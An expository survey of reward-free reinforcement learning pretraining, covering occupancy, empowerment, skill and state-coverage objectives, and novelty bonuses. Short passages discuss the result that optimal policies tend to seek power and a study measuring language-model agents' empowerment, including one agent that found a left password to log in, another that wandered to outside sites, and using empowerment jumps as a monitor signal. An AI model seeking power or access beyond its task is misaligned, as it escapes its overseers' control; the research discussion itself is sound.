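# Reward-free exploration and skill discovery as preparation for unknown tasks

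## The problem of preparing for a reward that is not yet known

Reward-free pretraining, also called unsupervised reinforcement learning, trains an agent before anyone has decided what task it will perform. The agent first spends a long time acting in an environment that gives it no task reward. During this phase, different methods reward the agent for having many reachable futures, visiting many states, or learning many recognisably different behaviours. Someone then supplies a reward function that defines the downstream task, and the agent has to do well on it with little or no further practice.

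Preparing an agent before its reward is known is meant to reduce the training that each new task requires. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that play Go and StarCraft at a very high level, but Laskin and Yarats (2022), in *The unsupervised reinforcement learning benchmark*, point out that most such programs can solve only the task whose reward they were trained on. Training a separate program for each of many tasks would probably take billions of steps per task. Language models avoid a similar problem because they are pretrained once on a large body of text and then adapted to each task with little further training. This approach does not transfer directly to a reinforcement learning agent, because the agent's own actions determine which data it sees, so something in its training has to lead it to varied data.

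### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and selects an action. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and produces a number, the reward. This is a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Suppose a small robot is in a house. The state is the room it occupies, the actions are the doors it can go through, and one possible reward function gives 1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. If the owner decides to reward the bedroom instead, the best policy changes but the house does not. Pretraining is possible because the robot can learn how the doors connect the rooms before it learns which room is rewarded.

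The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return.

Many tasks are divided into episodes, repeated trials that each end with a reset to a standard starting state. A reset undoes the agent's changes to the environment but not its learning. Resets matter most in environments with absorbing states, which the agent cannot leave no matter what action it takes.

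The same discounting gives a measure of where a policy spends its time. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, define the discounted state occupancy of a policy $\pi$, which for a finite set of states is

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s).$$

The factor in front makes the occupancies of all states add up to 1. If the agent follows its policy and has probability $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step, $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that it stops in $s$. For example, if the robot starts in the hallway, moves to the kitchen in one step and stays there, its occupancy at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.1 for the hallway and 0.9 for the kitchen.

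Occupancy is useful here because it does not depend on reward. Once a reward function $r(s)$ on states is given, the expected return is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,r(s)$. The kitchen-bound robot gets a return of 9 if each step in the kitchen gives a reward of 1, and 0 if only the bedroom gives reward.

### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the methods measure breadth in bits. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is

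$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, works out some typical values: 1 bit for a fair choice between two outcomes, about 3.32 bits for ten equally likely ones, and 2 bits for the next position of an agent that moves up, down, left or right with equal probability from the middle of a grid.

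Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one quantity by knowing another. It is defined as $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where the second term is the entropy that remains in $X$ once $Y$ is known. In the grid, the agent's move determines where it lands, so the mutual information between move and landing place is the full 2 bits. If the wheels slip and the agent lands on a random neighbouring square whatever it tries to do, the landing place still has an entropy of 2 bits, but the mutual information drops to zero. Entropy alone therefore cannot show whether the agent controls where it lands.

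### Two phases

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure for three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and an arm with a three-fingered gripper. The agent's networks start with random weights. For up to two million steps, the agent acts, adds each observation, action and next observation to a buffer, and updates its networks. Instead of a task reward, these updates use an intrinsic reward that the agent computes from its own experience, such as the novelty of what it has just seen.

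After pretraining, the experimenters keep the weights, empty the buffer, and let the agent act for another 100,000 steps, now with the task's reward. They measure its performance, then return to the same pretrained weights for the next task. The four-legged robot has to stand, walk, jump and run, with the same pretraining for all four tasks. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes the general setup as M steps without reward, followed by N steps to solve the task, with N far smaller than M. In the robot benchmark, M is twenty times N.

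Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter version. Their agent explores for K episodes and records the states it visited and the actions it took. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function that an adversary may have designed, and has to compute a near-optimal policy from the records alone. A method is better if it can do this with a smaller K. *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments* (2021) explains that this version differs in having no fine-tuning phase, so exploration has to be good enough for the worst possible reward. A good score on the robot benchmark is weaker evidence of stored knowledge, because the agent can still learn much during its 100,000 fine-tuning steps.

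How the agent learns the reward also matters. It may be given a formula, which lets it calculate the reward for any state it remembers, or it may discover the reward only by reaching the right place. Pratticò and colleagues argue that the second case is the usual one where rewards are sparse, and that methods which need to evaluate the reward on old data do not apply to it. Jin and colleagues are less worried, because thorough exploration visits every state and action that matters often enough to learn the reward too. That is right if the environment gave rewards during those visits, or if the agent can go back. The earlier visits alone do not reveal the reward for a task that did not yet exist.

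### What passes from one phase to the next

There are five things an agent can bring with it, and each gets used differently.

The simplest thing to carry over from pretraining is data. The agent labels each stored transition with the new reward and trains on the result without acting again. *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends this because it uses information from all of pretraining, whereas handing over the final policy keeps only the end product. The agent can also use the data to build a model of the environment, which estimates where each action leads from each state. Jin and colleagues compute such a model from their data and pass it, together with the reward, to a standard planning algorithm.

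The other three are stored in network weights. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers adapt them. A representation is an encoder that turns raw observations, such as camera images, into a short list of useful numbers. Researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a new network on top. The weights of an exploratory policy serve as a starting point, since an agent that already moves around widely is more likely to find a rare reward. Fine-tuning can erase what the policy learned in pretraining, which is called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained version.

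The last is a set of skills. A skill is one behaviour of a policy that takes an extra input, called the skill code. The same network might produce forward walking with one code and a somersault with another. The simple way to use skills is to try them all, keep the one that earns the most reward, and improve it. A more ambitious way is to train a second controller to pick a code based on the current state.

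Breadth in one of these does not guarantee breadth in the others. Pratticò and colleagues observe that a method can discover many states during pretraining and still finish with a policy that spends nearly all its time in a small region. The agent's buffer would still contain diverse data, but the robot benchmark discards the buffer, so the agent would benefit from its exploration only to the extent that the exploration had shaped its weights.

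### Repertoire and option-keeping

An agent's repertoire is the set of outcomes it can bring about, whether the ability is stored in its weights, its model or its data. Roboticists already use the word. *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret, 2019) uses "repertoire" for a large and diverse set of policies learned in simulation, from which an algorithm later picks whatever suits the situation, such as damage to a six-legged robot.

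Option-keeping is a preference, within an episode, for states from which the agent can still reach many outcomes. "Preference" here describes which actions the policy selects and does not imply desire.

An agent can have a wide repertoire of skills without keeping its options open, and vice versa, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the house robot has learned the way to all ten rooms, one of which is a cellar whose door locks behind it. It may still roll straight into the cellar whenever going there is rewarded, even though this cuts it off from the other rooms. When its owner carries it back to the hallway the next morning, it knows all ten routes as well as before. An untrained robot whose program happens to halt it in the hallway is the opposite case, because every room is still open to it but it cannot find its way to any of them on request.

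An agent that is always reset can explore every dead end and learn from it. Without resets, the first trap it could not escape would stop it from learning anything more, so it would have to avoid such traps. Most published experiments use resets. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that people or special engineering repeatedly return the agent to its starting conditions, and that a robot learning continually in the real world would not have this help.

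In hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent plans in large steps made up of smaller ones, "option" is a technical term for a reusable sub-policy. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a policy, a condition for stopping, and the set of states in which the agent may start it. In their example, opening a door, the agent can start only where there is a door and stops once the door is open. Xie and colleagues treat "option" and "skill" as synonyms. An agent with many options in this sense has a large repertoire, but it does not necessarily keep its options open in the everyday sense.

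### The fork example

An environment with six states is enough to show how these ideas differ. The states are a start, a hub R, and four absorbing states L, A, B and C.

| Current state | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | left | L |
| Start | right | R |
| R | one of three | A, B or C, as the agent chooses |
| L, A, B or C | any | no change |

Every move is deterministic. An episode lasts two moves, after which the environment resets to the start, so an agent that goes left spends its second move in L. Exactly one of L, A, B and C is the rewarded state, each with probability 1/4. An episode earns a reward of 1 if it ends in that state and 0 otherwise. Each possible rewarded state defines one downstream task, and during reward-free pretraining the agent does not know which task it will face.

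In this environment, a full repertoire means being able to end an episode in L, A, B or C on demand. Option-keeping means favouring R over L because A, B and C can all still be reached from R.

### From many rewards to broad reach

Suppose that pretraining an agent for broad reach does help it with rewards nobody has yet specified. The reverse question is whether multitask reward, meaning ordinary rewards from many tasks, leads an agent to favour broad reach without a bonus for exploration or reach. It might, because an agent trained this way also faces varied demands.

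The inference is not valid as it stands. Exercise helps people do many jobs, but that doesn't mean doing many jobs makes people exercise. There is, however, a serious argument for a similar conclusion. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They illustrate this with a left-or-right choice much like the fork. Their theorems concern optimal policies, and they leave learned policies to future work.

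Some evidence about learned policies points the other way. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that language-model agents optimised mainly for completing tasks often settle on a course of action too early, before exploring their surroundings, and that rewarding exploration helps. This finding concerns exploration rather than having a repertoire or keeping options open, though exploration may be a way to acquire a repertoire.

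The information an agent has when it acts probably matters a good deal. A task-conditioned policy receives the task as an input, so at the start of the fork it can use information about which state is rewarded. Without that input, the agent has to choose between left and right without knowing where the reward is. Even if both agents trained on the same four rewards, there is no obvious reason to expect them to learn the same habits.

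## Empowerment: measuring how many futures an agent can choose between

Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about from its current state. It is expressed in bits, and it is zero in states where the agent's choice of action makes no difference that the agent can perceive. Calculating it requires no task reward, so an agent can use it as an intrinsic reward during pretraining.

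### One quantity behind sugar, status and money

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) as part of a hypothesis about animals. One wrong action can kill an animal, and they doubted that deaths alone, in the small populations evolution works with, could teach a species what to do in every situation. Animals might therefore also follow a general signal that immediately rates their current situation. Sugar concentration, social rank and money are each too specific to be that signal, but the researchers argued that all three provide options. Sugar gives a bacterium time to move elsewhere, rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello had already found that, other things being equal, a position with more available moves is better.

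Counting moves is too crude in general, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues instead count the results that the agent can distinguish with its own sensors. For example, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as one result if the agent senses only which page is open, but as two if it also feels its hands move.

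In *Empowerment*, a survey of the work that followed, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) start from the observation that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and would rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and imprisoned. They attribute all of these preferences to preparedness. They distinguish a weak hypothesis, that organisms behave as if they were raising their empowerment, from a strong one, that organisms actually compute it, and do not defend the strong one for living things.

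Salge and colleagues also suggest an experiment that bears on multitask reward. They propose evolving simulated agents for an objective other than empowerment and checking whether their empowerment rises. A rise would be interesting but ambiguous, because evolution can give an agent better sensors and limbs, which increase its options in every state, without making it more inclined to choose states with many options.

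### The definition

The mathematics comes from telecommunications. A noisy telephone line has a capacity, which is the most information per use that can get from one end to the other, whatever the sender chooses to send. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the message and its later sensor reading as what arrives. In the notation of states and actions,

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a;\, s' \mid s).$$

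Here $a$ is a sequence of $n$ actions that begins in state $s$, $s'$ is the state $n$ steps later, and $p(a)$ is a probability distribution over action sequences. The maximisation varies $p(a)$ and holds the environment's responses fixed. The result therefore depends on the state, the environment and the agent's body, but not on how the agent usually behaves. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell.

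Split into entropies, the mutual information here is

$$I(a;\, s' \mid s) = H(s' \mid s) - H(s' \mid a, s).$$

Randomness unrelated to the agent's actions, like that of the slipping wheels, adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out. For example, a screen that shows one of eight pictures at random, whatever the agent does, adds 3 bits to each term and leaves empowerment unchanged. This is the main advantage of empowerment over measures of variety alone, since an agent rewarded for variety might watch the screen forever.

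Noise that interferes with an agent's control reduces its empowerment. If an agent can choose between three doors and always gets the one it picks, its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If it gets the door it picks only 90% of the time and otherwise goes through one of the other two at random, about 0.57 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain after the choice, and its empowerment falls to about 1.02 bits.

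The original definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which the agent observes each new state before acting again. The two can differ a good deal. Suppose the three doors at R in the fork example swap places at random before each episode, and the agent can see their order only when it gets there. An open-loop agent can then control only whether it ends up in L, which is 1 bit, while a closed-loop agent can deliberately reach any of the four end states.

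### Empowerment in the fork

Nothing is random in the ordinary fork, so the distinction disappears. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) show in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that empowerment in a deterministic environment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach at the chosen horizon.

| State | Horizon | Reachable end states | Empowerment |
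|---|---|---|---|
| Start | two moves | L, A, B, C | $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits |
| Start | one move | L, R | $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit |
| R | one move | A, B, C | $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits |
| L | one move | L | $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits |

The agent's actions carry the full 2 bits about the outcome only if all four outcomes are equally likely. An agent that tossed a coin between left and right and then picked a door at random would end half its episodes in L, and its actions would carry only 1.79 bits. Mohamed and Rezende derive the best distribution, which gives each action sequence a probability proportional to one over the number of sequences that end in the same place. If the agent has three possible second moves whichever way it goes, three sequences end in L and get a weight of 1/3 each, while the sequences ending in A, B and C get a weight of 1 each. The agent should therefore go left a quarter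 of the time.

By contrast, an agent that seeks out empowered states goes right in every episode and never visits L, because R has 1.58 bits of empowerment and L has zero.

The same calculation yields two policies that are easy to confuse. One realises the capacity of the start state by spreading the agent over everything it can reach from there. The other moves the agent to states of high capacity, though it may never use that capacity. Mohamed and Rezende's agents follow the second policy and use the spreading distribution only for internal planning, though the paper mentions acting on it directly as an alternative. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* likewise uses this distribution to score states, not to predict behaviour.

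The choice between the two policies affects what the agent can learn during pretraining. The spreading policy collects experience of all four end states, so the agent can learn a skill for each. The state-seeking policy preserves the agent's options but learns nothing about L, which is the rewarded state in one task out of four. Skill-discovery methods are closer to the spreading policy because they maximise the mutual information between a skill code and the states that follow.

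The state-seeking policy can produce useful behaviour even without a task. *Keep Your Options Open* tests it on a standard control problem, a cart with a pole hinged on top. The agent can push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and its empowerment is the channel capacity between ten successive pushes and the pole's final angle. Once the pole tilts past a critical angle, it will fall whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to zero. An agent that always chooses the push leading to the state with higher empowerment balances the pole without being rewarded for it.

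Klyubin and colleagues concede that someone might want the pole to fall to the right, which would make upright the wrong final state. But an agent can easily let an upright pole fall to the right, and it cannot raise a pole that has already fallen. They conclude that a highly empowered state is a good guess at where to be when a goal may suddenly appear. The argument is persuasive for this cart, but it depends on the other states being easy to reach from the upright one. In the fork, the agent cannot reach L from R.

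### Estimating it

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes empowerment exactly in small environments. It starts with a guess at $p(a)$, measures how much each action sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome, shifts probability towards the sequences with more distinctive outcomes, and repeats until the distribution settles. The amount of computation grows quickly. Five actions and a horizon of five steps already give 3,125 sequences, and a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible values. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as unsuitable for a robot that has to compute its empowerment while it acts.

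Mohamed and Rezende replace the exact calculation with a lower bound that a neural network can learn:

$$I(a;\, s' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(a \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s, s')\big].$$

The network $q$ predicts which actions the agent took from its starting and ending states. If the predictions are always correct, the second term is zero and the score reflects the full variety of the agent's actions. Any uncertainty lowers the score. In the fork, the network can't determine which second move the agent made after entering L, so that move correctly adds nothing. The network trains on ordinary experience and needs no model of the environment. Because the bound can only underestimate empowerment, a state may appear to have little of it because the network has not yet learned to infer the actions taken there.

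In rooms with up to 400 states, where empowerment could be computed exactly, the bound peaked in the same places as the exact value, such as the middle of a large room. Mohamed and Rezende then tried worlds too large for exact computation, always with a horizon of five steps. In one, empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then at the door that the key opened. In another, lava flowed through a maze and the agent built a wall that held it back.

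Contrastive estimators turn the problem into a recognition test. From the current state, a network has to pick out the state that really came later from a group that also contains later states from other moments. One version of the network knows the agent's action and another does not. If knowing the action makes the true future much easier to pick out, the action had a large influence. The difference between the two networks' scores estimates

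$$\log \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{P(s' \mid s)},$$

and its average is the mutual information. This average covers only the actions the agent actually took, so without a further search over $p(a)$ the method does not give the capacity.

### Where the measure fails

Empowerment depends on the horizon, and the definition doesn't specify how long that should be. Suppose the fork has a passage between the start and R, and every move from the passage leads to R. With a horizon of one step, the passage and L both have zero bits of empowerment, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With a horizon of two, the passage has 1.58 bits, and the agent goes that way. Klyubin and colleagues describe a similar case in a hunting predator, which uses energy and gives up short-term options during the chase but gains many more if it catches its prey. A longer horizon helps, but the number of action sequences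 grows exponentially with its length.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this dependence explicit with a matrix that selects which components of the future state count. If an agent in the fork could sense only whether it was in L, then A, B and C would look alike and the empowerment of R would fall from 1.58 bits to zero. Too much detail can inflate the value instead, since an agent that sensed the exact position of each finger could gain many bits by waving its hands. Whoever chooses the sensors therefore partly decides what matters, even though the formula contains no task.

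An agent that maximizes empowerment may stay where it is, which is the most serious problem for pretraining. Suppose an agent in a large empty hall, divided into squares, can move in four directions or stand still. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. In a corridor one square wide, it could reach only 11 squares, or 3.46 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment one step at a time will therefore not leave the hall by the corridor, whatever lies beyond. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not drive exploration, and present it as a complement to curiosity-based rewards. It identifies preferred states once the agent knows its local surroundings, but an agent with high empowerment may know very little about the rest of the world.

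Finally, empowerment counts outcomes regardless of their value. Making L a thousand times more valuable than A, B or C would not change any entry in the table above. Empowerment also drops by the same amount whether people give up options freely or lose them by accident. A couple who have a child can no longer travel wherever they like, so an assistant that maximised their empowerment might try to stop them from having one.

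### Effective empowerment and average reward

The example of the child comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, in which Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained robots to increase a human partner's empowerment. Instead of taking the maximum in the definition, they used effective empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under the policy it actually follows. They drew the later state at a random delay, with shorter delays more likely, and summed the mutual information over the whole run with the usual discounting.

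The two quantities can differ greatly. In the fork, the start state's empowerment over two moves is 2 bits for every agent. An agent that always goes right and then to A has an effective empowerment of zero, because its actions never vary and so carry no information. One that always goes right and then picks a door at random has 1.58 bits. An agent that learns which state is rewarded and goes straight there has the full 2 bits, provided the four tasks are equally common and the calculation does not treat the task as part of the state.

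Myers and colleagues use effective empowerment to connect control with reward. Their theorem is

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ is the human's effective empowerment and $J$ is the human's return averaged over many possible reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $e$ is about 2.718. Four assumptions are necessary:

- Every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely.
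- The environment is ergodic, meaning that the human can eventually reach every state.
- The human is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the expected return after that action. A larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1, so that the distant future counts for nearly as much as the present.

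The argument for the theorem is roughly that if a person's actions carry information about the distant future, they must also carry information about the person's goal. Actions chosen at random reveal nothing about the goal. For actions to depend on the goal, some must lead to noticeably more reward than others, so a given amount of information about the goal guarantees a minimum amount of reward.

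This lower bound on average reward can be weak. An effective empowerment of 1 guarantees an average return of at least 0.27 at $\beta = 10$, but only 0.027 at $\beta = 100$, even though the person chooses much better at the higher $\beta$. High average reward also does not imply high effective empowerment, so the theorem does not show that training on many rewards would raise effective empowerment.

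Absorbing states are a further problem because one step of the proof assumes that each action's effect fades over time, so that where the person is far in the future depends on their goal and not on any single move. In a fork without resets, one move to the left determines everything that follows. The proof therefore does not apply to the kind of environment where keeping options open matters most.

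The uniformity assumption is also strong, because people do not value all states equally. Myers and colleagues say that other reward distributions would need a correction term favouring the states that tend to be rewarded. Their result averages what a partly rational agent achieves, unlike power in Turner and colleagues' sense, which averages what optimal policies achieve.

The method helped some simulated partners, but Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the robot passes ingredients to a partner whose policy imitates human players. In the most cramped kitchen, the robot trained on effective empowerment scored about 91 points, against 69 for a robot acting at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the partner's reward.

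### Measuring language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses effective empowerment as a test rather than a training signal. Agent benchmarks need hand-written tasks with checkable answers. If empowerment tracked general ability, one could score an agent from a recording of its work without knowing what it was supposed to do.

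Their estimator, EELMA, applies the contrastive method to text. A pretrained language model converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers, and small networks learn to recognise true later observations, with and without the action as input. The estimator receives no goal or reward, but the agents do have goals, because the researchers prompt them with varied tasks to produce varied behaviour.

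Song and colleagues first checked the estimator in two games small enough to count outcomes directly. In one, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares containing boxes. Its empowerment was lowest when fixed boxes confined it to two squares, higher when there was a way out, and highest when it could move the boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves disks between three rods and cannot put a larger disk on a smaller one. Positions with the disks spread over several rods scored higher than positions with all of them on one rod. Across these checks, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly computed values.

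The estimator was less reliable when a language model reworded the descriptions of each position. Its estimates stayed close to the true values in the grid, but in the Tower of Hanoi its average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295. However, the paper reports small errors for both games in its main comparison.

Within the games, changes that made agents better at their tasks also raised their effective empowerment. When agents did not reason step by step before each move, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Adding boxes or disks widened the gap between what the agents achieved and the capacity available to them, and their rewards fell.

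The realistic tests ran four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a set of mock websites. Newer models have since overtaken all four. On three of the four sites, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted task reward, though each figure is based on only four models. On the shopping site the two were unrelated, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

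Pooling all 16 combinations of model and site lowers the correlation to 0.39. Simpler measures did worse, with correlations of 0.16 for the entropy of the pages visited and −0.04 for state coverage. With only 16 points, though, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as 0.39 about one time in seven. The high figures suggest that empowerment can rank models within one environment, but they give little support for comparing scores across environments.

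Two of the failures show that an agent can have high empowerment while failing its tasks. On the mock version of Reddit, Qwen left for outside websites in about 40% of its runs. It failed its tasks, but its empowerment stayed high because its actions led to many different pages. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents with software tools, empowerment rose with model size for airline tasks but fell with model size for retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time. On the retail tasks, the smaller models invented a variety of invalid commands, and each produced its own error message, so their actions had distinct but useless effects.

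Song and colleagues also looked for single actions that open up a large part of an environment. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the password on another page for the agent to find. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits for typing a valid username or password and −0.09 for an invalid one. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the minus sign reflects estimation error. A monitor could use such jumps to find moments when an agent gains access to something important, without a list prepared in advance.

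Such a jump would not show why the agent logged in. Here the assigned tasks required logging in, so an agent that only followed instructions would have done the same. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent seeks power.

The fork shows that an agent can have high effective empowerment without preferring to keep its options open. The agent that goes wherever the reward is has an effective empowerment of 2 bits and no preference for R over L. An agent that insists on going right, even when it knows that L is the rewarded state, gives up one of its four outcomes and can have at most 1.58 bits, although it is more attached to open options. To detect that attachment, an experimenter would have to tell each agent that the reward is in L and see which way it goes.

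## State coverage: rewarding an agent for visiting as much as possible

An agent that seeks empowerment may never leave a large hall if the only way out is a narrow corridor. Coverage methods reward the agent for spreading its time over as many states as it can. If a rare reward could be in any state, an agent that visits them all has a good chance of finding it.

### The maximum-entropy objective

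Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, look for the policy whose state occupancy has the highest entropy:

$$\max_\pi H(d^\pi).$$

In the fork example, if only the final state of each episode counts, the best policy is the spreading policy from the discussion of empowerment, which goes left in a quarter of its episodes and reaches the full 2 bits. If the start and R also count, the best share of left turns falls slightly, to about 22%.

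No fixed reward function can express this objective. For any fixed reward, at least one deterministic policy is optimal, and in the fork a deterministic policy ends every episode in the same state, so the entropy is zero. Rewarding all four end states equally does not help, because then every policy earns the same return, including one that always goes to A. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) use this argument in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* to show that standard reinforcement learning with a fixed reward cannot capture every goal that depends on the occupancy.

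Hazan and colleagues' algorithm solves this by repeatedly changing the reward. It maintains a collection of policies. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from the collection and follows it to the end. In each round, the algorithm estimates the occupancy of the whole collection and sets the reward of each state to roughly $-\log d(s)$, so rarely visited states have higher rewards. It then finds the best policy for that reward and adds it to the collection. If the first policy in the fork goes to L, the next reward is higher at A, B and C, and the next three policies go to those states in some order. With equal weights, as in Zahavy and colleagues' version, the four policies together cover the end states evenly, although each policy reaches only one of them.

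Entropy in this sense is computed from state visits averaged over episodes, so it can be high even when a single episode covers very little. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a three-state environment in which every policy that maximises the entropy of state visits picks a state at random and stays there. These policies do not take an action that would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works.

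### Practical signals of novelty

In a small environment, the agent can count its visits $n(s)$ to each state and receive an intrinsic reward such as $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. Counting fails with camera images because almost every image is new in some detail. So researchers have looked for signals that are high in unfamiliar places and fall as those places become familiar.

**Prediction error.** The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) pays the agent when it fails to predict the result of its own action. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, define the reward as

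$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ is an encoder, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction a network makes from the current encoded state and the action, and $\eta$ sets the scale. Predicting raw pixels would be a mistake, since an agent watching leaves in a breeze would be surprised forever. The encoder therefore learns from a different task, which is to work out from two successive images what action the agent took. Leaves are no help with that, so the encoder has no reason to represent them. With this reward alone, an agent learned to get through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

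**Random network distillation (RND).** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and the predictor $\hat f$ learns to imitate its output on the observations the agent has encountered. The reward is the remaining error:

$$r_t = \big\lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

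The target's output has no meaning of its own. The method works because the predictor usually matches the target better on inputs that resemble its training data. Burda and colleagues checked this by training the predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training data rose.

**Disagreement.** Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models to predict the next state, each with different initial weights and a different random sample of the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

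$$r_t = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big\lVert f(s_t,a_t;\theta) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f(s_t,a_t;\theta)] \big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Where the agent has plenty of data, the models make similar predictions. The reward formula doesn't include the actual next state, so the agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it.

**Nearest neighbours.** Two methods from 2021, Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel's APT and Denis Yarats and colleagues' ProtoRL, estimate entropy from distances. In a region the agent has visited often, the encoded states in its memory lie close together, and in a rarely visited region they lie far apart. A state's distance from its neighbours therefore shows how rare it is. APT, as researchers usually implement it, pays

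$$r_t = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big\lVert z_{t+1} - z^{(j)} \big\rVert\Big),$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the encoded new state and $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(k)}$ are its $k$ nearest neighbours. ProtoRL pays the distance to the $k$-th neighbour alone, $r_t = \lVert z_{t+1} - z^{(k)} \rVert$. It also learns a set of typical encoded states, called prototypes, and draws the states for comparison from around each of them. This way the comparison covers everything the agent has explored, even if most of its recent data comes from one place.

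### The attraction of noise

Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can fail: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the lack of data indicates novelty. Randomness causes the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors stays in front of a screen of static.

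Prediction error keeps rewarding an agent for watching a coin toss. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the agent has seen. The disagreement reward falls to zero, because with enough data all five models predict 0.5. The RND reward also disappears, because its target depends only on the observation that has already arrived, and the agent soon learns the target's output for both heads and tails.

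ICM's encoder can ignore a television that changes by itself, but not one that the agent controls. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both ICM-style and random features, although some agents eventually learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

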